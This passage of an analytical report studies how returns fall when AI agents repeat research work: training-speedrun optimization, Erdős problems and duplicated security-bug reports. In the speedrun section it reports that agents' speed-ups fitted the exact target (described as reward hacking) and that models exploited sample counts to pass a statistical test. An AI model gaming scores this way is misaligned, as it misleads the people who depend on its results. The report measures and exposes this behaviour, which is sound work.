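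METR expects that better software would make the runs cheaper without changing the horizons much. For example, even if Opus 4.8 had made its entire 1.44% gain for free, its horizon would have been only $3,600, but the saving would have risen from about $950 to the full $3,600. Wasteful experiments therefore affect a buyer's saving more than they affect the horizon.

The starting point may have shortened the horizons, because record 78 already included improvements made by other AI systems. METR had first tried starting from the much older record 12 and found that the models remembered later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and did so. METR left those runs out of its evidence. No model showed any knowledge of the records after number 78.

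### False progress in a noisy score

Running the same training code twice gives slightly different times. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best time will tend to keep one that got a lucky measurement, even if no version is really faster.

Suppose that none of an agent's changes has any effect, and that the measured training time varies with a standard deviation of 0.3% (an assumed figure). The table shows how much faster the best version will look on average:

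| Useless changes tried | Apparent gain, one timing each | Apparent gain, average of eight timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.75% | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | 1.16% | 0.41% |

The apparent gain keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so on a chart it would look like real discovery with diminishing returns. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions in its run. That many useless versions, each timed once, would give an apparent gain of about 0.9% in this example, nearly as large as the real gain METR confirmed. METR had told the agents to confirm promising versions with eight timings, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

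Researchers can correct for this by measuring the chosen version again and ignoring the measurements that led to its selection. The new measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, so on average they give the true time. METR reran every version reported as progress at least 40 times, along with the three best from each $500 of spending. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 then disappeared.

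Choosing the best of the repeated scores brings back a little of the bias. With 60 candidates, 40 timings each and the same assumed noise, the bias would be about 0.1%. This is small compared with Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain, but it would matter for a model that had gained only a few tenths of a percent.

### Which changes were worth merging

A change can make the benchmark faster and still be useless to anyone else. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the five main changes from each of the two best models. These are the verdicts, with the agents' own estimates of the gains added up:

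| Verdict | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, worth merging | 1 change, 0.6–0.8% | 2 changes, 0.9% |
| Mergeable but less general | 2 changes, 0.7% | 2 changes, 0.2–0.3% |
| Rejected as brittle | 1 change, 0.55% | 1 change, 0.5% |
| Rejected as having no effect | 1 change, about 0% | none |

The estimates add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.65% for GPT-5.5, well above the confirmed gains of 1.5% and 1%. Lucky measurements or changes with partly overlapping effects could explain the difference.

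The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, a step that GPT-5.5 had identified as slow from its training logs. Opus 4.8's best idea was to give more of the training schedule to the final stage, which uses longer passages of text. With this change, the model being trained reached the target about 60 steps sooner.

Both rejected speed-ups depended on the exact target error. Opus 4.8 stopped training when the error first reached the target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target. METR considers these a form of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The maintainer thought freezing parts of a network late in training was reasonable in general, but that these versions fitted the target too closely.

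Seven of the ten changes were mergeable, but they accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those seven alone gave speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, respectively. At METR's price, people would achieve the same for about $2,250 and $1,250. A rough calculation from the same fitted curve suggests that, if the mergeable part of Opus 4.8's gain arrived evenly through its run, the best plan would be to switch to people after spending about $650, which would save about $200.

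Even the mergeable changes were mostly small adjustments to settings. The maintainer said they would be less useful for other models than the new designs and system changes that people often contribute. The best human ideas have been useful well beyond the speedrun. For example, Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that came out of the speedrun, was later used to train large commercial models such as Kimi K2. METR's horizon measures only the seconds such an idea saves in the speedrun, so it undervalues people's work if their changes are more general than agents' changes.

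The earlier records by AI systems don't show whether agents' ideas are generally shallower. METR found four records credited to an AI system, always alongside a person, and rated none as deep. But it saw little difference between these and typical recent human records. One of the systems, Station, discovered that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. None of the teams disclosed what they spent or how many attempts failed, so these records can't be used to calculate returns.

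### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. His system, autoresearch, tests a change in a five-minute experiment, keeps it if the score improves, and otherwise undoes it. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments. Together, the improvements cut a larger model's training time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

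Keeping every change that improves the score can produce false progress, and a few of the kept changes only altered the random seed, the number that determines how training is randomized. The test on a larger model partly guards against this, since a lucky seed is unlikely to help a different model. The test is evidence that the total gain is real, but it doesn't show which of the 20 changes contributed to it.

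The 11% gain is several times what METR's agents achieved, partly because Karpathy's code had more room for improvement. The time on his project's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* fell from 3.04 hours on 29 January to 2.76 hours a week later. METR's agents started from code that people had been refining for almost two years.

In a second round, the agent cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, or by another 8%. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to take ideas from the NanoGPT speedrun. It still did a lot of tuning, but it also changed the model's design, and some of those changes helped. Because the agent was importing human discoveries, as the early speedrun contributors had, the second round can't show what it would have found with another two days on its own, even though the 8% cut looks like a much better return on repetition than the apple-picking model allows.

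### Later speedruns

In June 2026, a social-media post by Yiping Wang, which Backlist copied, credited the company Recursive with using AI to cut the main speedrun's record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If the post is right, the same 3% gain from human labour would have cost about $7,400 at METR's price. The post doesn't include the cost of the AI work.

A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds and mostly limits contestants to changing the optimizer, the rule that updates the model's weights. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human result at the time.

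By August, the human record claim stood at 2,600 steps. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models a total of 153 times from a baseline of 3,290 steps, without internet access. These are the results for five of the stronger models, with the last two columns calculated:

| Model | Steps cut in the first day | Steps cut in total | Days | Steps cut per day after the first | Elasticity of steps cut to time |
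|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 | 37 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 | 66 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 360 | 3.6 | 75 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 | 81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 | 23 | 0.36 |

All five models kept improving after the first day, but with diminishing returns. The elasticities are rough because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one. The first-day figures therefore come from the better starts, which makes later progress look slower. The table also leaves out the cost of the abandoned runs.

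Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. The share might be slightly higher under equal rules, because Prime Intellect used a stricter test than the contest did. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline passed Prime Intellect's test only at 3,290. If the human record also needed 40 more steps to pass that test, Fable 5 would have closed about 87% of the gap.

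The stricter test guarded against false progress. An agent could claim a record only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a fixed margin. A version exactly at the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand claims. In earlier experiments, models had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Some agents also found that they could detect smaller gains for the same money by training the two versions they were comparing from the same random seed, which removes most of the noise.

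The results also fit the apple-picking model, which predicts that an agent starting from unoptimized code will stop short of the best human result, while one starting from good human work can go beyond it. In August, without access to human records, GPT-5.5 got no lower than 3,234 steps. In May, when the agents could draw on earlier contributions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat the human result of 2,990. The May agents also had far more computing time, so the starting point can explain only part of the difference.

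Almost every model in the August test found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled methods already in the literature. When the score is a single number, repetition means that another run or another model spends much of its budget rediscovering the same changes. Prime Intellect also cites evidence of similar limits from Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents with 2.7 days on eight H100 chips recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

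The best runs contradict one of the model's simplifications, that improvements are independent, like separate apples. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse individually but better together. Opus 5 set a new record by retesting a setting it had already tried under an older version of the code. Kimi K3 removed two changes behind an earlier record because a later one had made them useless. Each new change altered the value of others, so an agent could make some improvements only after it had made earlier ones.

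## Open mathematical problems and results already in the literature

In the speedruns, an idea from an old paper was as useful as a new one, because training time fell either way. With an open mathematical problem, the proof is the only result, so rediscovering a published one adds nothing to public knowledge. Comparing runs with each other can't show that a proof was already published. That requires a literature search, which can miss earlier proofs.

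### The Erdős list

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, especially in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In early 2023 he put a couple of hundred of them on a website, mainly for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The list now has more than 1,200 entries, from minor curiosities to central questions in their fields.

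Bloom warns on the open entries that the label reflects his current belief and that papers he doesn't know about may partly or completely solve the problem. In practice, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. This is strong evidence that a famous conjecture is unsolved, because specialists would have heard of a solution, but weak evidence for an obscure question, whose answer may be in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Google's Gemini, for example, found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already settled problem 1089.

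### Ten solutions that were ten papers

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that in October 2025 mathematicians were starting to use GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to the Erdős problems on Bloom's list. Later that month, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that the model had found answers to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made partial progress on another 11.

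Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. GPT-5 had located ten published papers that he had missed but proved nothing new. Sébastien Bubeck, also at OpenAI, had made similar claims and conceded that the model had found only solutions already in the literature. Weil deleted his post.

The confusion came from the word "unsolved". Ten entries on the list could change from open to solved, but the search produced no new mathematical results. It was still useful, because nobody needs to spend months on those ten problems now.

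The episode drew much more attention to the list, and the mathematician Terence Tao set up a public tracker of AI contributions. It keeps apart AI proofs with no known predecessor, AI proofs that somebody later matched to earlier work, and cases where an AI only located an existing solution. A proof can move from the first group to the second whenever somebody finds an old paper, so the number of new proofs is always provisional. Bloom explained in the Lean community's Zulip archive (2026) that his site now takes each problem's status from the tracker, though he still sets by hand the color that marks it as solved or open. (Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.)

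### Counts from the tracker

The first and last rows below come from snapshots of the tracker's database that Willems (2026) charts over time in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The middle row comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. The approximate figures and the 565 are calculated from the published figures.

| Date | Problems listed | Resolved | Open |
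|---|---|---|---|
| First snapshot | about 1,133 | about 402 | 731 |
| 1 September 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

About 174 problems were resolved, but the list also grew by about 88, so the number of open problems fell by only 86. The October database also records Lean solutions for 318 problems.

"Resolved" includes old solutions that somebody has only just noticed, so the increase overstates the number of new discoveries. Dating the solutions is also difficult. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used the year of the paper that Bloom cites for each solution, although Bloom warns against this. The resulting series rises in 2024, which METR can't explain, and again in 2026, along with a surge of solutions credited to AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence of acceleration.

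### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely mention the ones they don't, and that the cost, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with earlier literature are often unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to remove most of these doubts in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 entries, from the 652 open problems. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, where a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

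An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A checker accepts the proof only if it establishes exactly the given statement and adds no assumptions. The agent has no internet access, but it can search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of spending and 72 hours of work.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent setups, and the total rose to five:

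| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 179 | |

The 179 assumes one completed attempt at each of the seven conjectures that Astra didn't retry.

Unlike a repeated bug report, a repeated proof of the same problem can give a stronger result. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Problem 126 asks for a lower bound on how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of $n$ numbers. Astra's three arguments give bounds that grow like $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$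 and $n^{1/2}$. Someone counting resolved conjectures would call the later proofs duplicates, even though the $n^{1/2}$ bound is a stronger theorem.

### What the $220,000 covers

Epoch AI puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. If the larger figure includes the smaller, as it appears to, three further resolutions cost about $200,000, or $67,000 each. However, a footnote about prices changes this calculation.

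OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the software calculated the agent's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a metered $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the actual prices. This excluded the $405 disproof of problem 1, although it came from the same run.

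So the 68 attempts really cost about $36,000 to $38,000 (arithmetic), and they resolved three conjectures. The reported $20,000 seems to count each attempt only up to $300. Using actual spending gives a different picture of the returns:

| Stage | Approximate cost | New resolutions | Cost per new resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt at every conjecture | $37,000 | 3 | $12,000 |
| All later attempts | $183,000 | 2 | $92,000 |

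The marginal cost is more than seven times the initial average, and the elasticity between the two totals is about 0.29. Both figures are based on very few solutions, and the setup changed between the stages.

The prices of the individual proofs don't reflect this. The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 together, about 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest was spent on failed attempts.

Much of the later budget may have been spent on the wrong kind of attempt. The roughly 131 later attempts cost about $1,400 each on average, but the proofs of problems 548 and 571 cost only $363 and $617. A cap of $620 per attempt would have allowed both proofs and limited total spending on the later attempts to about $81,000. That cap is chosen in hindsight, and an agent that knows its budget may work differently under a tighter one. But the proof of 548 cost less than the failed first attempt had been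 allowed to spend, so starting again mattered more than having a bigger budget.

Conjectures 548 and 571 were each resolved in only one of three attempts, so the Good–Turing estimate is that another attempt at every conjecture would yield about 0.7 new resolutions. At $1,400 an attempt, trying the 63 unresolved conjectures once more would cost $88,000, which suggests a cost of about $130,000 for the next resolution. Two successes are too few for a reliable forecast, but the estimate is consistent with the rising cost so far.

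These figures include the cost of writing the proofs in Lean, which can be much harder than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. An agent that wrote ordinary proofs might have solved more of the 68 for the same money, but people would have had to check them.

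### Tao's long tail

Tao attributes the early successes to the mix of problems on the list. A few famous problems have resisted experts for decades, but hardly anyone has tried most of the others, and some of these can be solved with standard methods. An AI system can attempt them all with little effort, so it solves the easiest first. After the first wave of solutions, he said that the more of the work an AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. Solutions that an AI produced alone were mostly short and used standard techniques. In many cases, people then found earlier papers that proved a very similar result in a similar way.

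The account resembles the apple-picking model, in which an agent quickly uses up what it can reach. Bloom's experience also supports the account. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten until the website drew attention to them. They also describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean library. The agent resolved nine statements (2.5%) from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

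The results since August fit less well with the idea that AI is solving the listed problems in order of difficulty as Bloom judged it. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, many of them through a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the set, while hundreds of less prominent problems stayed open. The solved conjectures include problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, and problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962.

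Part of the explanation may be that laboratories try famous problems more often. The tracker was probably also out of date, since it shows only 11 more resolved problems between 1 September and 17 October. Human judgments of difficulty also seem to be a poor guide. Adamczewski and Bloom called the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture "surprisingly short and elegant". People can always call a problem easy after it is solved, so a fair test of Tao's account needs difficulty ratings from before the attempts. Bloom's selection comes closest to providing these, and he had warned that some of the problems might have simple solutions.

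Problems on other lists from before the AI wave have been resolved more slowly. Ben Green's 100 open problems had 13 dated resolutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. METR counted three more full or partial resolutions after his December 2025 revision, and an AI contributed to two of these. The Open Problems Project in computational geometry lists 78 problems, of which 17 have been resolved, none by AI. METR compiled these counts before the October release.

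Tao's account fits well when one model works through a list. Astra quickly resolved three of the 68 problems, then needed far more money to resolve two more. The account is less useful for predicting results across models, because a newer model can solve problems that the previous one repeatedly failed on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems where, according to the company, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The ten solutions reportedly cost about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that one would also have to count failed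 attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged some failures, but the company didn't disclose how many there were or what they cost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released far more work, this time from a model it hadn't made public. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Counting manuscripts therefore gives almost twice as many results as counting families.

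This time OpenAI said how many problems it had posed, about 4,000, so roughly 9% led to a published family. But it published only the results it considered significant, and some of those may turn out to be wrong or already known. Nobody outside the company knows how hard the 4,000 problems were, so comparing this rate with Astra's two of 68 is meaningless.

The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each of the 4,000 problems took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. The total could be higher, because failed attempts often use their whole budget, as Astra's did. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

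One pass over many different problems wouldn't show diminishing returns, even with complete cost figures. If the problems come in no particular order, trying twice as many yields about twice as many solutions. Returns start to fall when the model goes back to problems it failed on, or when the worthwhile questions run out. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself poses some of the problems, because these are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the supply of questions may never run out, but the number solved will be a poor measure of their value.

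Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and 719 manuscripts remain. Manuscripts that build on each other can fail together, so they don't count as independent findings.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). By my calculation, that leaves about 216 families whose main result people must check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, with some possibly serious errors.

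**Novelty and interest.** Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 372 results were already known. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). These were one person's impressions of a small part of the release, but they suggest that far fewer results are worth an expert's attention than are correct.

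### Auditing a claim of novelty

A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new, because the checker only tests whether the proof establishes the formal statement. The proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

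An audit should start from the exact statement of the problem. In the search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the agent settled problem 741 under two meanings of "density", but the question remained open under a third. An older paper may also prove a stronger theorem in different terms, so auditors should search for equivalent statements and general theorems that imply the result, as well as for the problem's name.

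How strongly a failed literature search suggests that a proof is new depends on how often the search finds earlier solutions when they exist. Researchers can estimate this rate by including test problems whose obscure solutions they already know. Suppose the search finds 80% of those solutions, and it finds earlier solutions for 40 of 100 AI proofs. The true number of rediscoveries is then probably about 50, so about 10 of the 60 apparently new results are also rediscoveries. This estimate assumes that the test solutions are as hard to find as earlier solutions to the problems the AI solved.

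The audit also needs to record when any earlier solution first became public, when the model's training data ends, and when the run took place. The model could have recalled a proof published before its training cutoff, even if it cites nothing. An agent with internet access could also have looked up a later proof. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated had a published cutoff after June 2026, and all 68 solutions appeared later than that. For future models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before their cutoff. When a possible source appeared just before a model's cutoff, it can help to run an older model whose training data ends before the source appeared. If the older model solves the problem, it can't have done so by remembering that source. A failure would prove little, since the older model may simply be weaker.

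The First Proof project avoids memorization in another way, by using problems that its contributors have already solved but whose proofs they have never published or posted online. Every correct AI answer is therefore a rediscovery that the model could not have memorized. This makes the project a good test of ability, but it can't measure new discoveries.

Only specialists in the field can judge how much of a new proof is new, because dates can't settle it. Tao describes a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. In First Proof's second round, 30 referees assessed 39 submissions for correctness, novelty and citations, with two or three referees on each. At the same ratio, one submission from each of OpenAI's 372 families would need about 290 referees. Many of those referees would come from fields where there is already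 more and more to read. In combinatorics, new papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

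## When separate teams find the same flaws

Whoever finds a security flaw tends to keep it private until somebody has fixed it. Other teams therefore usually can't check whether a flaw is already known, as a mathematician can with a proof by searching the literature. Several teams can pay to find the same flaw, each believing that its finding is new.

### Private and social returns

Take the program with 10 easy findings and 100 rare ones, and suppose that several teams each make ten runs on it, at $100 a run, before anyone fixes anything. Each team finds 19.6 flaws on average, but the teams increasingly find the same ones (arithmetic):

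| Teams | Findings, added up over the teams | Distinct flaws | Flaws that only the last team adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 39 | 28.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 98 | 49.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 196 | 73.4 | 3.9 |

Every team pays about $51 per finding, including the tenth. But the tenth team's $1,000 adds 3.9 flaws to those the other nine have already found, or one new flaw for every $258. The private return, which is what a team gets for its own money, stays the same as more teams join, while the social return, which is what all the teams together gain from another team's spending, falls by 80% by the tenth team.

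Duplicates also create work for the people who receive them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) assume in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to validate a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, the 122 duplicates from ten teams would cost between $6,100 and $61,000 to process, compared with $10,000 for the searches. Recognizing a duplicate may be quicker than checking a new claim, but in open-source projects volunteers often do this work.

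The usual argument for searching is that it leaves attackers fewer flaws to find. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questions whether this happens, because its data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If attackers would rarely find a flaw, fixing it prevents little harm. Fixing a flaw that attackers would use to do $100,000 of damage is worth $5,000 if they have a 5% chance of finding it, and $20,000 if they have a 20% chance. A high rediscovery rate therefore makes the first report more valuable, but a second report of the same flaw is still worth almost nothing.

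A flaw is worth most to attackers when nobody else knows about it. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, writes that the top price for a working exploit rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. He takes this as evidence that discovery isn't becoming a commodity. But as Pesoli and colleagues point out, these prices buy exclusive and reliable access to well-defended devices, which may require several flaws and much more work. So they are a poor guide to the cost of finding one more flaw.

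### Two estimates from 2017

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often independent finders discover the same flaw. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Ablon and Bogart, published by the research organization RAND, covers 207 flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years. It counts a flaw as rediscovered when it becomes public. According to CyberScoop, 0.87% of the flaws had been rediscovered after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

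Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used flaws that people had reported to software makers, almost all of high or critical severity. They counted the share of flaws that at least two separate parties had reported:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
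| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The studies' rates differ most over short periods. After three months, the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, or 11 and 23 times RAND's figure. After a year, Chrome's rate was only about twice RAND's. The gap narrows partly because Herr's team could observe duplicates only until a fix came out, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that already has a patch. The flaws in RAND's private collection stayed unfixed, so other people could go on finding them for years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint talk by Herr and Ablon, notes that the choice of interval can change the rate significantly.

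The two studies also differed in the flaws they covered and who found them. RAND's flaws came from a group that collected them for use in intrusions, and are probably harder to find than the average reported bug. RAND also compared this one group with the public record, so it didn't count criminals who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr's team counted matches between any two reporters, including Google's own automatic testing system. Their rate is more useful to a company deciding how quickly to release a patch, while RAND's is more useful to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

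Both rates depend on good records. Herr and colleagues lowered their first figure for Chrome by about three percentage points because some duplicates came from the same person or from repeated automatic reports. Records can also miss real duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. The rate seems to be higher for less serious flaws. At the bounty company Bugcrowd, it was 16.9% in the most severe category and 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

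Across the four programs, 87% of the flaws had a single reporter. If the reports came from repeated runs on frozen code, that share would suggest that most flaws were still unfound. Here it is much weaker evidence, because each patch removes a flaw before other people have had much time to find it.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Two people now report the same bug to the Linux kernel's private security list every day, which "never happened before," according to Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026). He says the list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and perhaps ten a week over the following year, when the increase was all worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 it has received five to ten a day, and most are correct.

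In May, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complained of "enormous duplication" from different people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* story. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that he said people spend all their time forwarding reports or explaining that the bug was fixed a week or a month ago.

Higher volume would cause some of this duplication even if AI tools were no more alike than human researchers. If ten times as many reports arrive and people look for the same range of flaws, each report could match ten times as many others. The share of duplicates then also rises about tenfold, as long as that share stays small. Tarreau's figures imply that volume rose more than tenfold, so we can't conclude from the complaints alone that AI has made searches more alike.

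The timing of reports is better evidence that the teams are alike. The kernel's new documentation describes several researchers reporting the same bug, often on the same day. They may be reacting to the same event. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has noticed that whenever it announces new flaws, many researchers immediately have their models look for similar mistakes (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and related posts). The release of a new model could have the same effect.

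Neither Tarreau nor Torvalds gives a duplicate rate, so nobody can compare their experience directly with the 12.7% from 2017. Bounty platforms could show how much the rate has changed by publishing current figures for each level of severity, as Bugcrowd did that year.

Both projects have responded by handling more reports in public. Torvalds argues that a bug found with AI is by definition hardly secret, and the kernel's rules now send such reports straight to the relevant maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware. On the private list, researchers couldn't see what others had already submitted. Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Researchers who see an open report can avoid writing up a duplicate, though usually only after they have used up their search budget. Open reports also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before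 a fix comes out, a risk Stenberg accepts for less serious flaws.

Reports don't always pile up as expected. The curl team accepted no reports in July, and Stenberg expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual when the team resumed (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and earlier posts). In the first week of August, the team received seven reports and had confirmed one new flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).

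### The order of scans on curl

When maintainers fix flaws between searches, later teams can't find the same ones again. There are fewer duplicates, but the later teams also appear to be worse at finding flaws. Suppose tool A detects each rare flaw in the example with probability 0.01 per run and tool B with probability 0.02, while both detect the easy ones half the time. Each makes ten runs, and the maintainers fix everything the first tool finds before the second one starts (arithmetic):

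| Order | First tool finds | Second tool finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 19.6 | 16.5 | 36.1 |
| B, then A | 28.3 | 7.8 | 36.1 |

Tool B is better, but it finds fewer flaws than A if it goes second. The total is the same in either order.

Something similar may have happened at curl, where these were the main scans:

| Period | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to early May 2026 | AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security | 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more security flaws |
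| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 security flaw and about 20 other bugs |
| August | Mythos and Codex Security | nothing more |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 of them confirmed as security flaws within days |
| November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 claimed security flaws, 5 of them confirmed |

The Mythos report in May listed five "confirmed" security flaws in curl. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three described behavior that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug.

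Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was notably better than the earlier tools. He also said its count was lower because the first tools "had many more and easier bugs to find". Both remarks are fair, but the second greatly weakens any comparison based on the counts. After at least 200 fixes, a better, equally good or somewhat worse tool could have found just one security flaw.

In August the order reversed. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, then scanned curl and filed 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents this as a six-to-zero win for his company. A tool that goes last usually finds less, so the result is better evidence for AISLE than its earlier totals were.

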